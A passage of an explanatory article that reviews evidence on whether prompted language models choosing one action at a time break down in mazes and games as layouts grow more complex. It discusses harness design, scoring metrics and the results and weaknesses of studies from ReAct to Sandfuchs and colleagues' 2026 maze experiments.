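# Language models choosing one action at a time from a prompt: where this control breaks down as environments grow more complex

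## What does it mean for a language model to act one step at a time from a prompt?

A language model takes in text and produces more text. People can use one to steer a robot through a simulated building or play a text adventure by describing the situation in words, asking for one action, carrying it out and asking again. This method is called next-action control. It needs a second program, the harness, which builds the model's input, passes its actions to the environment and selects what to keep between steps. The control is prompt-only if nobody has trained the model's weights (the numbers it computes with) for the task and the model may not write code, use tools or consult an outside planner. All its information about the particular task then comes from its input.

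Studies since 2022 have reported that this kind of prompt-only control works in simple settings but breaks down as the environment gains branches, dead ends and hidden parts. However, the models have changed a good deal since those studies, and some of the studies tested something slightly different, so it matters exactly what each experimenter asked the model to do.

### One turn of the loop

One example is a maze six characters wide and six high. A hash is a wall, a dot is open floor, R is the robot and E is the exit.

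```
######
#E...#
####.#
#.##.#
#R...#
######
```

The robot sees only the cells that touch its own, diagonals included. The harness gives away the position of the exit, keeps on the map whatever the robot has already seen, and fills the rest with question marks. At the first step the model gets this:

```
??????
?E????
??????
#.#???
#R.???
###???
```

A prompt needs more than a map. Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, ran the same kind of loop on a 19×21 grid with a 5×5 view. Along with the map, their prompt included a paragraph on the robot's task, a legend for the symbols, a table of the four moves with the required answer format, and a status block with the last move and its result.

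Suppose the exit is straight above the robot and the model replies "up". The harness first checks that the reply names one of the four moves. Sandfuchs and colleagues asked for the direction both as a word and as a number, so that they could detect a mismatch. Then the environment tries the move. If a wall blocks it, the robot stays where it is and the next prompt reports the move as invalid. *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these two kinds of failure. A reply may fall outside the set of actions, or it may name an action in the set that does nothing in the current state.

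Here "up" is legal, and the new observation looks like this:

```
??????
?E????
###???
#R#???
#..???
###???
```

The way up is closed, so the robot has to step back down and go around on the right. It takes 11 moves in total, when 9 would have been enough.

Written as a formula, each turn is

$$a_t = G(\text{instructions}, h_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $G$ is the model and $h_t$ is the history the harness supplies, with the current observation at its end. Zhao and colleagues, whose notation this adapts, take $h_t$ to be the complete record $[o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t]$ of observations and actions. Many harnesses supply less than that, and some supply more. Since the weights stay fixed, nothing passes from one step to the next except through $h_t$.

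### What the history holds

If a harness keeps no map and sends only the current 3×3 view, then after "up" and "down" the robot is back where it began, and the model receives exactly the same input as at the first step. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input will repeat these two moves until the step limit ends the run. A better model would not fix this, because the input no longer shows that the upper passage is closed. Some randomness in the replies might get the robot out, but only by chance.

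Sandfuchs and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving revealed cells on the map. Their model gets only the current map and the one immediately before it, because longer histories had led to confusion and looping. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes a similar grid harness, which maintains a list of cells confirmed as free or blocked and adds new feedback on the four neighbouring cells. In both cases, the harness keeps track of the known cells, so the model only has to read them from the prompt.

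Other harnesses send only the last few steps. BALROG, a collection of games for testing models, builds its prompt from past pairs of observation and action, and an example in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) caps the text history at 16. Sending the full log is still the most common choice. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) call the full log sufficient by construction, since the harness discards nothing, but they point out that the model must then find the useful facts in a growing log at every step. Most of the log is often unnecessary. In one family of household tasks, they replaced it with a short program that tracks a few facts, which cut the input by 71%, while success fell from 100% to 96%.

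The model can also keep notes. In the text maze from *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026), one version of the agent must write down the state of its exploration and its next intentions before every move, and the notes stay in the log. *STAMP* (2026), a system for operating phone apps, uses a mixed form that keeps the last five rounds in full and reduces everything older to the actions and the model's memory notes.

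Reasoning models write out extended reasoning before they answer, while instruction-tuned models, the older kind, answer without long deliberation. With reasoning models, it has become important whether the harness sends that reasoning back at the next step or discards it. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) compared two official harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. One returns only the model's visible replies and drops the oldest turns when space runs out. The other also returns the reasoning and summarises old turns. The same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 9 points out of 100 on four games with the first harness and 72 with the second. The size of that gap is unreliable because Lencevicius picked games with a large published gap, counted one run per game and harness, and on one game saw two runs of the same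 configuration differ by 40 points.

### Set-ups that look similar

In one-shot planning, the model writes the whole sequence of actions at once, with no feedback in between. *Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) tests this with mazes. The model receives the complete maze as text and must return the full path as a list of coordinates, which counts as a success only if every move is legal. For the small maze above, the answer would be three moves right, three up, three left. An illegal fourth move would make the whole answer fail, whereas in the loop the robot would bump into a wall and the model could try something else. One-shot results may therefore understate what the same model could do with feedback. However, the model can also fail in the loop by repeatedly returning to the same positions.

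There is a range of plan lengths between the two, with next-action control at the short end. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats plan length as a separate setting. Its conservative agents plan only as far as observed facts allow, for instance into the next unexplored room, while its aggressive agents assume the missing facts, plan all the way to the goal and replan when the environment rejects an action.

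Training a model on the task is different from prompting it. A developer can have the model imitate recorded runs of a stronger one, or reward it for success over many attempts (reinforcement learning). *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys both methods. A model trained this way may still choose one action at a time, but its weights now hold knowledge of the environment that no prompt gave it. The distinction is hard to apply to the large commercial models, because nobody outside the companies knows what they were trained on. Sandfuchs and colleagues think it plausible that the OpenAI models in their comparison had seen related tasks.

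Other systems hand part of the work to an algorithm. Huang and colleagues have some of their models write a formal description of the problem, which a classical planner (a search program for such descriptions) solves. In one condition of Jiang and colleagues' study, a simple program walks the corridors and calls the model only where a decision is needed. The agents of Zhao and colleagues are a borderline case. Their weights don't change, but they are no longer prompt-only, because a model writes Python functions that combine several moves into a new action. A single choice can then carry the agent much further.

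These distinctions determine what a result is evidence for. When a planner finds the route, success shows little about the model's own ability to find one. A model that fails when it has to write out the route without feedback might still succeed with it. Even two studies of plain next-action control may not be comparable if their harnesses differ. In a small number of runs on mazes of 5×4 cells, Potapov found that GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time with the plain log and 60% when it wrote notes. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collect larger differences from programming tests, including a model whose score differed by nearly 48 percentage points between two harnesses. They argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. Their demand that researchers disclose the harness applies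 to maze studies too, but their figures do not, because the paper is a position paper and most of its cases come from coding, where harnesses also differ in the tools they offer.

### Global structure and partial observability

Global structure means the features of an environment that determine which action is right but can't be inferred from the immediate surroundings. The closed passage in the small maze is an example, because "up" looks at least as good as "right" from the starting cell. Entering a dead end like this wastes few moves if it is one cell deep but many if it is twenty cells deep.

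A fork can be worse, because both branches may look fine for a long time. In Sandfuchs and colleagues' hardest layout, the exit is above the start and the way up is open, but the shortest routes begin to the left or right. The first few views contain no sign of this.

The third example is a door whose key lies elsewhere. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a grid in which a door blocks the path to the goal until the agent has walked over the key. The right move may then lead away from the goal, because the agent first needs a key that is not in the nearby cells.

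An environment can be large without being complex. Crossing an empty hall of 100 by 100 cells from corner to corner takes 198 moves, yet any step towards the exit is correct. A long winding corridor also takes many steps but offers no choice of route. Experiments often increase size, route length and complexity together, which makes it hard to tell why the model failed. The three layouts of Sandfuchs and colleagues share one grid size and have shortest routes of 26, 25 and 24 moves, so mainly the arrangement of the walls changes. Arghal and colleagues vary grid size and wall density separately. Since denser walls also tend to lengthen the route, they break their results down by distance to the goal as well.

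Jiang and colleagues measure a maze's structure by the number of decision points on the solution path, the number of dead ends per open cell, and the total length of the wrong branches relative to the length of the solution. The small maze is easy by all three measures. It has one decision point (the start), one dead end among 11 open cells, and a wrong branch of one cell compared with a solution of nine moves.

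An environment can also be partially observable, meaning that the model sees only part of its true state at each step, whether or not the environment has much global structure. In the standard formalism, which Li and colleagues set out, the environment is in a state $s_t$, an action $a_t$ moves it to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives only an observation $o_t$ that depends on the state. A belief state assigns a probability to each state the environment might be in, given everything the agent has seen and done so far.

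Studies differ in what they hide from the model. Arghal and colleagues show the whole grid at every step, so the model can in principle choose well from the current observation without needing the history. Sandfuchs and colleagues hide the map but always give the robot's coordinates. In Potapov's mazes, the player cannot see even the neighbouring cells and discovers a wall by walking into it. Some of these mazes also have rivers that carry the player in an undisclosed direction, so the player can no longer be sure of its position.

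### How researchers score a run

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal within a step limit. This rate depends heavily on the limit chosen. Sandfuchs and colleagues allow 400 steps, more than 15 times the length of the shortest route. Arghal and colleagues stop a run at one and a half times the length of the shortest route, so a slow success counts as a failure. Potapov reports that on one set of 3×3 mazes, GPT-5 Mini succeeded in 65% of attempts within 70 steps and in 37% within 35.

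When the task is to explore, researchers use the share of the map revealed as the score. In the small maze, the harness shows 10 of 36 cells at the start and 13 after the first move.

Path efficiency compares the steps taken with the oracle path, the shortest route for someone who already knows the whole map. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, combined it with success in a single number, success weighted by path length (SPL). A failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores

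$$\frac{L}{\max(L, P)}$$

where $L$ is the length of the oracle path and $P$ the length of the path taken. SPL is the average of these scores over all attempts. The 11-move run above scores 9/11, or 0.82. The measure is compact but it merges two different faults: an agent that always arrives by a route twice too long scores 0.5, and so does one that takes perfect routes and arrives half the time.

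Many studies report the two parts separately and average the steps over successful attempts only, which can make a model that rarely succeeds look competent. On the easiest layout of Sandfuchs and colleagues, with five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-235B reached the exit in one attempt out of 13, about as often as a robot moving at random (8%). In that one attempt it took 93 steps, against an average of 282 for the random robot.

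Every results table should include a random-action baseline, because chance does surprisingly well in small mazes. A random walk solved 24% of the attempts on Potapov's 3×3 set within 70 steps, while GPT-4o Mini, given the full log, solved 11%.

At the other end of the scale, the oracle path is a harsh standard because it relies on a map the model doesn't have. The first move in the small maze was a reasonable guess, and it took two extra steps to find out that it was wrong. Any explorer without the map will sometimes lose steps this way. The fair comparison would be with a good search algorithm under the same restricted view. Sandfuchs and colleagues deliberately left such algorithms out, so their gap between model and oracle reflects both poor choices and information the model could not have had. Anderson and colleagues expected agents to fall short of the oracle, and considered an SPL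 of 0.5 a good result in reasonably complex environments that the agent has not seen before.

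## Where did the claim that such control is brittle come from?

Sandfuchs and colleagues write in the discussion of their maze results that "prompt-only next-action control remains brittle as global structure increases". They support this with their own runs and two earlier papers, one from 2022 on household plans and one from 2024 on text grids. They make much the same point in their literature review, where they add a third paper, *ReAct*, from 2022.

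To support the whole claim, an experiment would have to test a model that is only prompted, choosing one action at a time, in environments whose structure varies. None of the three papers did all of this, and *ReAct* mostly reported success.

### Household plans written without looking

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked whether language models already know enough about everyday life to direct a household robot. They tested several models without further training, including GPT-3 and Codex (OpenAI's model for writing code). They gave each model one worked example and the name of a new task, such as "make breakfast", and the model wrote a list of steps. The 88 test tasks came from VirtualHome, a simulated home. Ten people judged whether the steps would complete the task (correctness), and the simulator checked whether it could carry them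 out (executability).

Plans from the largest GPT-3 model scored 78% on correctness. Human-written plans for the same tasks scored 70%, though the people writing them had to use a restrictive editor. But the simulator could run only 8% of GPT-3's plans. The problem was often wording, such as "open TV" instead of the simulator's command "switch on TV". Other plans left out a step that people take for granted, like opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

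The remedy is one-shot planning with a corrector for the wording, though it resembles next-action control. The model proposes a single step, a second language model replaces it with the most similar of 47,522 permitted steps, and the corrected step goes into the prompt before the model proposes another. This raised executability to 73%, while correctness fell to 66%. The model finishes the whole plan before the first step runs in the simulated home, and Huang and colleagues list among their limitations that the models get no observations or feedback.

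They did not vary the environment's structure either. They ran the plans in seven homes and averaged the results. The closest result to a complexity effect is that GPT-3's uncorrected plans averaged almost ten steps and rarely ran, while the much smaller GPT-2's averaged about four and ran 39% of the time. This comparison is misleading, because many of the small models' runnable plans just repeated the worked example. The paper shows that a prompted model can write a sensible plan that doesn't fit its environment, but it provides almost no support for the claim about next-action control.

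### A loop that worked

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, did run the loop. Their model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, was only prompted. At each turn it could either act or write a "thought", a line of reasoning that changes nothing in the environment. Formally, they enlarge the set of actions $A$ to

$$\hat{A} = A \cup \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible pieces of text. After a thought $\hat{a}_t$ there is no new observation, and the history simply grows to $h_{t+1} = (h_t, \hat{a}_t)$. The model can therefore write down a plan or a note on its progress and read it again later.

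The main test of acting was ALFWorld, a text game set in simulated homes. The player has to find an object and do something with it, such as heat it or examine it under a lamp. The player sees what is in a place only after going there. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert program more than 50 steps. The prompt contained two worked examples of the same type of task.

PaLM succeeded in 71% of 134 new games with the best of six prompts that included thoughts, 48% with the worst and 57% on average. Its best prompt without thoughts reached 45%. BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert runs for each task type, reached 37%. A version of GPT-3 reached 78%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products, PaLM bought a fully suitable item in 40% of 500 attempts with thoughts and in 30% without them. An imitation-trained agent succeeded in 29% and human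 experts in 60%.

This was next-action control by prompting alone, under partial observability, and in 2022 it beat agents trained for the task. On the question of brittleness, it mainly shows that the loop can work. Yao and colleagues did not vary the layout of the homes in any controlled way, so their figures cannot show whether success declines as global structure grows more complex. Success ranged across task types from 83% on average for heating an object to 24% for placing two objects. These differences don't follow the number of subtasks, since the success rate for placing a single object, with no heating involved, was 65%.

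In a separate test, where the model answered questions by searching Wikipedia, Yao and colleagues found that it often repeated its previous thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. They suspected the cause was their method of generating text, which always picks the most probable next word. Researchers later saw the same error in maze studies.

### How close the examples have to be

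The best-known objection to *ReAct* concerns the worked examples in its prompt. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) changed only those examples and kept the ALFWorld games the same. They published a first version in May 2024 as *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They used newer models because PaLM was no longer available. The table gives the percentage of games each model solved.

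| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only, no thoughts | 34 | 44 | 70 | 43 |
| Thoughts between actions, as in *ReAct* | 28 | 51 | 27 | 57 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 47 | 62 | 40 | 50 |
| Empty phrases instead of thoughts | 30 | 41 | 37 | 30 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 2 | 48 | 10 | 50 |
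| One of two examples from another task type | 28 | 18 | 20 | 60 |
| Both examples from another task type | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The last row is the most important. When both examples showed a different type of task from the one being tested, every model failed almost completely, although the rules of the game stayed the same and the task types share up to 80% of their actions. With six examples, one for each type, success returned to about its old level in the models whose input had room for them, so one matching example was enough even alongside five that did not match.

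Bhambri and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 Instruct examples of putting one object somewhere and then asked it to put two objects there. The model only had to do the same thing twice, yet its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. The task itself may explain some of this drop, since two-object games were the hardest type in *ReAct* even with matching examples.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitated the examples and that the thoughts contributed little. The evidence for imitation is strong, because the collapse in the last row is far too large to be chance. The evidence on thoughts is less clear. GPT-4 did much better without any, but Claude 3 Opus lost almost half its successes when empty phrases replaced them. GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 games per prompt, which at a success rate of 30% gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the smaller differences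 in the table mean little.

Two of their other results are even weaker evidence. GPT-4o failed every ALFWorld game because it added explanations to its actions and the harness could not parse them. In WebShop, all the newer models stayed below 10%, while PaLM had reached 40%, but these figures are not directly comparable because Bhambri and colleagues didn't have the original shopping requests and had to draw a new sample.

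The critique therefore shows that this control is brittle when the prompt changes. It does not show the same for complexity, because the homes did not become more complex between the second row of the table and the last. Sensitivity to the prompt also makes it harder to interpret studies that do vary the environment's structure. If an experimenter makes the mazes harder but keeps the same examples, the examples resemble the task less and less, and success could fall for that reason alone.

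### Larger grids and other graphs

The one cited paper that varied structure is *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Its environment is a grid with walls, pits and exactly one valid path to the goal. The prompt lists the position of every obstacle, so nothing is hidden. The researchers trained their main model, the small open model Llama-3-8B, rather than only prompting it. They used 50,000 grids of up to 10×10 cells for training and 3,000 grids of up to 20×20 for testing.

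They tested the model with both one-shot planning and next-action control. Under next-action control, it had at most 200 steps, and after each move the harness reported the new position and listed the moves that would not hit a wall or a pit. A model trained to give only the moves solved 19% of the grids with one-shot planning and 32% with next-action control. About 22% of the test grids were no larger than the training grids, so a model would score roughly 19% by solving most of those and hardly any larger ones. Next-action control did better on the larger grids, mainly those where one side stayed short.

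The failure was not inherent in acting step by step. Kim and colleagues trained other versions of the model to write out a search before moving. These versions listed the moves from each cell and where they led until the goal appeared, then traced the route back. The best of them solved 76.5% of the grids in one go and 88.5% step by step. Another version, which had learned to explore by walking until it got stuck and then backing up, solved 94.5% but took much longer routes.

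Kim and colleagues also defined a measure of how complex a grid is:

$$C = \sum_{s=1}^{L} \log A_s$$

Here $L$ is the length of the correct path and $A_s$ is the number of legal moves at its $s$-th cell. A random walker follows the path without error with probability $e^{-C}$, so errors are more likely as $C$ rises. The training grids reached a complexity of about 15. Beyond that, the performance of models without a written search dropped sharply, while models with a written search still solved over 40% of grids at a complexity of 25. Kim and colleagues suggest that complexity may matter more than grid size.

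This comes close to the claim about global structure, but a high complexity $C$ can mean either many branches or just a long path. Stepping back counts as a legal move, so even a corridor with no forks adds $\log 2$ for every cell. The small maze from the earlier example has a complexity of $9 \log 2$, or about 6.2, although the robot faces only one real decision in it.

The paper's test of models that were only prompted is much smaller, with 100 grids. GPT-4o and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 solved none with up to four worked examples. Prompts that demonstrated written reasoning raised this to 1% at best. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved none without examples, 18% with one and 38% with four. The jump after one example suggests that some of the zeros may reflect the answer format. Kim and colleagues do not say whether these models planned in one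 go or step by step, and they don't break the results down by grid size. Scores of zero throughout show that the task was too hard for the model, but not whether performance declines as structure increases.

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023), which Sandfuchs and colleagues do not cite, provides better early evidence on structure. The paper tests eight models, from GPT-4 down to the small Alpaca-7B, by prompting alone, using short texts adapted from experiments on human planning. In the simplest one, a lobby has two doors. One leads through a series of rooms to a chest with 10 dollars and the other to a chest with 50, and the model has to say which room it would enter first to make the most money. Follow-up questions move the money, reroute a door or block a passage.

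The same kinds of question were asked about six different graphs (networks of places and connections), ranging from simple lines and trees to "community" graphs, in which tightly connected clusters have few links between them. In a statistical model of success, the type of graph contributed most to the fit, with a chi-squared value of 3,432, followed by the language model (2,358), the type of question (2,080) and the setting of rooms, people or objects (304). The language models did well on a few tasks with simple structures, where recalling the described routes was enough. On other tasks, their answers included connections that did not exist or went round in loops.

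Momennejad and colleagues showed that structure strongly affects how well prompted models perform, but they did not test next-action control, because the text describes everything in advance and no environment carries out the moves. The graphs also differ in both depth and shape, so here too it's hard to separate the effect of branching from that of distance.

### What it was reasonable to believe at the end of 2024

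By then there was good reason to distrust prompted language models as planners in unfamiliar structures. They made serious errors on all but simple graphs, and their success in household games depended on examples of almost the same task. It was plausible that next-action control would get worse as mazes gained branches and dead ends, but none of these studies had tested this by having a prompted model choose one action at a time while varying the maze in a controlled way. *ReAct* also gave some reason for optimism, because it showed that a prompted model could get through long, partly hidden tasks with the help of feedback and written reasoning.

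The claim concerned the generation before reasoning models: PaLM, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. The exception was o1, which solved 38% of Kim and colleagues' grids when GPT-4o solved none. In a preliminary test on Nasir's (2024) *GameTraversalBenchmark*, where models must find their way across two-dimensional game maps, o1 scored 67.84%, which still left the benchmark unsolved. Nobody had yet tested reasoning models widely enough to say whether they shared the weakness. Sandfuchs and colleagues link outright failure to the instruction-tuned models typical of the years up to 2024, and say that the problem for the best reasoning models in their study is now inefficient routes.

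## What happens when a maze of fixed size gets more walls, branches and dead ends?

In a kind of test that the earlier studies had left out, Sandfuchs and colleagues kept the grid at 19 by 21 cells and changed only the walls inside it. They named their three layouts Easy, Medium and Hard, and asked nine prompted models for one action at a time.

The Easy layout has a single barrier between the start and the exit, and no dead ends. The robot can go round the barrier on either side, so the model mainly has to stop heading in the blocked direction and commit to a detour. In the Medium layout, two blocks of wall form an S-shaped channel with several shallow recesses that look like ways through from close up. The Hard layout is a nearly symmetrical maze with several branches and dead ends, and the tempting route straight up is not the shortest.

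The robot has its 5×5 view and a known position, and the map keeps every revealed cell. In the navigation task, the model has to reach the exit by a short route, and the map shows the exit and its surroundings from the start. In the exploration task, there is no exit, and the model has to reveal as much of the map as it can. Both tasks end after 400 steps, roughly one per cell.

Each model did both tasks twice, once with no worked examples and once with five. The examples show the four moves and one collision with a wall, which illustr
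ate the rules of the grid but not a strategy for solving a maze. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and all received the same prompt. Sandfuchs and colleagues accepted that this probably understates what each model could do with a prompt tailored to it.

### Which models reached the exit

The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the exit, first without examples and then with five. The number in brackets is the average number of steps in the successful runs. The shortest routes take 26, 25 and 24 steps.

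| Model | Type | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | reasoning | 100 (26) / 100 (26) | 100 (48) / 100 (44) | 100 (32) / 100 (32) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | reasoning | 100 (29) / 100 (28) | 100 (52) / 100 (46) | 100 (43) / 100 (40) |
| GPT-5-mini | reasoning | 100 (60) / 100 (28) | 0 / 0 | 100 (56) / 100 (50) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 30 (189) / 31 (160) | 0 / 8 (183) | 30 (207) / 54 (123) |
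| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 0 / 8 (195) | 0 / 31 (122) | 0 / 15 (114) |
| Qwen3-235B | reasoning can be on or off | 0 / 8 (93) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | instruction-tuned | 100 (106) / 100 (37) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | instruction-tuned | 100 (60) / 38 (91) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Mistral-Large | instruction-tuned | 0 / 23 (149) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 15 (168) |
| Random moves | | 8 (282) | 3 (316) | 7.8 (283) |

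GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with published weights, reached the exit in every run on all three layouts. The three instruction-tuned models, Mistral-Large, Gemma and Llama, never solved Medium, and only Mistral-Large solved Hard, in two runs with examples. Without examples, Gemma and Llama solved Easy every time but never solved Medium or Hard, which is the clearest evidence that this kind of control is brittle.

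Sandfuchs and colleagues attribute the split to training, arguing that only the models trained to reason before answering navigate well. The table only weakly supports this, because DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are also reasoning models, and both did far worse than Gemma on Easy. The three models that stand out all come from OpenAI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from anything else they share, which may include training on similar tasks. For Qwen3-235B, Sandfuchs and colleagues suspect that the prompt did not reliably switch its reasoning on. Their claim that size matters little is better supported, since QwQ-32B reached the exit more often than Qwen3-235B, which has about seven times as many parameters.

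The worked examples had mixed effects. They shortened GPT-5-mini's route on Easy from 60 steps to 28 and Gemma's from 106 to 37. Gemma's improvement fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that examples mainly help reasoning models. Llama's success on Easy fell from 100% to 38% when it received the examples, a drop too large to be chance. Most of the models with published weights also kept walking into walls, although the prompt forbids it. Only the three OpenAI models came close to zero collisions, and they did so only in navigation.

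### Up, right and stuck

A robot moving at random revealed 54% of the maze on Easy, 46% on Medium and 36% on Hard. Without examples, six of the nine models revealed less than the random robot on Easy and Medium, and five did on Hard. Llama revealed 35%, 16% and 16%. These figures contradict Sandfuchs and colleagues' description of the instruction-tuned models as competent at exploration.

The main cause was that the models chose two of the four moves, up and right, too often across all the layouts. This bias was strongest in the instruction-tuned models and in those that did worse than random. It was most apparent in exploration, where the robot has no exit to head for. Many models got stuck in corners with walls above and to the right, which block both favoured moves, and repeated the same few moves for tens of steps, sometimes for more than a hundred. The harness kept only the last two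 maps in the prompt, so the prompt gave little sign of how long a model had been stuck.

The exploration scores depend largely on where these corners are. On Easy, the usual trap was the upper right corner of the grid, and runs that ended there had revealed about 30–45% of the map. Medium has a much earlier corner, where the right-hand obstacle meets the outer wall, and runs that ended there had revealed 16–25%. Runs that avoided it often stalled at a second trap near the upper left obstacle, with 40–50% revealed. Hard has many such corners, and several models stopped at 16–29%. A model that scores 35% on Easy and 16% on Medium may therefore have made the same mistake in both but reached its first trap sooner on Medium, rather than become worse at handling branches.

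Such preferences also appear outside mazes. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, told seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, including directions in space, and asked each question 50 times with reasoning switched off. They scored the spread of the answers from 0 (always the same option) to 1 (all options equally often). On English text questions, scores ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5. An explorer with unknown cells on every side faces a similar choice, because nothing on the map favours one direction.

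The bias towards moving up is harder to isolate in navigation because the exit lies towards the top of both the Medium and Hard mazes. A model that heads up may be following this bias or making a sensible first guess. Turning the mazes upside down would leave their structure unchanged and show how much of the failure comes from the bias.

### Is Hard harder than Medium?

Sandfuchs and colleagues designed the three layouts as a controlled increase in difficulty, to show how control can degrade as global structure grows. However, the results suggest that Medium, not Hard, is the most difficult to get through. Random moves reached the exit in 8% of runs on Easy, 3% on Medium and 7.8% on Hard, so by this measure Easy and Hard are about equally difficult. GPT-5-mini never solved Medium and always solved Hard. DeepSeek-R1, with examples, succeeded in 31% of runs on Easy, 8% on Medium and 54% on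 Hard. GPT-5 always succeeded, but its routes without examples were 1.0, 1.9 and 1.3 times as long as the shortest ones. Gemma and Llama scored zero on both Medium and Hard, so their results don't show which of the two is harder.

A likely reason is that Hard offers several routes to the exit. The route straight up is only slightly longer than the best ones, so a robot that chooses wrongly at the start can still reach the exit. Medium has one main channel, and the robot can stray from it into the bays. Extra branches can therefore make a maze easier if they lead to the exit and harder if they end in a wall. "More global structure" covers both cases, so it is a poor measure of difficulty.

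The exploration results follow the order of difficulty more closely. Without examples, GPT-5 revealed 100%, 100% and 89% of the three layouts, GPT-5-mini 99%, 99% and 63%, and GPT-OSS-120B 100%, 99.5% and 59%. With examples, GPT-5 revealed everything, while GPT-OSS-120B dropped to 45% on Hard, not far above random moves. These results are better evidence that the strong models struggle with structure than their navigation results, in which two of them never failed. Some of the drop on Hard must come from the geometry, because random moves also revealed less there. But 400 steps were enough to reveal all of Hard, since GPT-5 did so with examples.

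GPT-5-mini's failure on Medium is odd because it revealed 99% of that layout without examples and 100% with them, which it could hardly have done without travelling through much of the channel. Yet when it had an exit to reach, it failed in every run. Sandfuchs and colleagues take the uneven results as a hint that the models have not learned planning rules that carry over from one combination of walls to another. GPT-5-mini may also have kept returning to the same blocked spot because the exit was visible.

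The larger weakness is that each level has only one layout. Repeated runs show how reliably a model solves that particular maze, and a single awkward corner can decide the result of every run. Shifting one wall on Medium might turn GPT-5-mini's 0% into 100%. Potapov used ten mazes for each combination of size and rules, with ten runs per model on each, which gives a much better idea of how a model handles mazes of that kind. The lighter models did poorly there too, and none did better than random moves on grids of 5×4 cells. Sandfuchs and colleagues also kept the grid size fixed, so their results don't show how models handle larger mazes, which other studies have tested.

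### Thirteen runs or ten

The captions of the results tables give 13 runs per entry, but that can't be right for every entry. DeepSeek-R1's success rate without examples was exactly 30%, whereas three successes in 13 runs would be 23% and four would be 31%. Every rate without examples is 0, 30 or 100%, which fits ten runs, while every rate with examples fits 13. The 7.8% for random moves requires far more runs than either.

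Either number is small. If a model's true chance of reaching the exit is $p$, then it fails in all of $n$ independent runs with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

A model with a true success rate $p$ of about 0.21 would fail all 13 runs 5% of the time, and one with $p$ of about 0.26 would fail all ten runs equally often. A score of 0% therefore suggests that the true rate is probably below a fifth or a quarter, but it does not show that the model navigates worse than chance. A robot moving at random on Easy, with an 8% chance of success per run, would fail ten times in a row 43% of the time. The difference between 100% and 0% is reliable, but most of the differences among the weaker models aren't. DeepSeek-R1's apparent improvement on Hard, from 30% to 54% with examples, could easily be luck.

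The paper also gives two sets of lengths for the shortest routes. The captions give 25 for Medium and 24 for Hard, but the discussion uses 24 and 26. The discrepancy makes little difference to how GPT-5's routes compare with the shortest ones. With the captions' lengths, its route is 1.9 times the shortest on Medium and 1.3 times on Hard, and with the discussion's lengths, 2.0 and 1.2 times.

### How much of the detour is the model's fault

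The strongest models no longer failed to arrive, so Sandfuchs and colleagues turned to the length of their routes. Without examples, GPT-5 took 48 steps on average to cross Medium, where 25 would do:

$$\frac{48}{25} = 1.92$$

GPT-OSS-120B took 52 steps, or 2.1 times the shortest route. Sandfuchs and colleagues conclude that the models rely on rough heuristics instead of a proper search, which leaves a persistent gap between their paths and the oracle path. They may be right about the heuristics, but the gap alone can't prove it, because the oracle path is computed using the locations of the walls.

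How many extra steps a robot takes without a map depends on the layout. On Easy, GPT-5 matched the oracle with 26 steps. A robot that walks straight up to a plain barrier and then goes round it covers no more cells than one that knew about the barrier from the start, provided both sides are equally short and it never has to turn back. Lacking the map therefore adds almost no steps on Easy. On Medium, a robot may have to enter a bay to find out that it is closed, which adds the steps in and back out.

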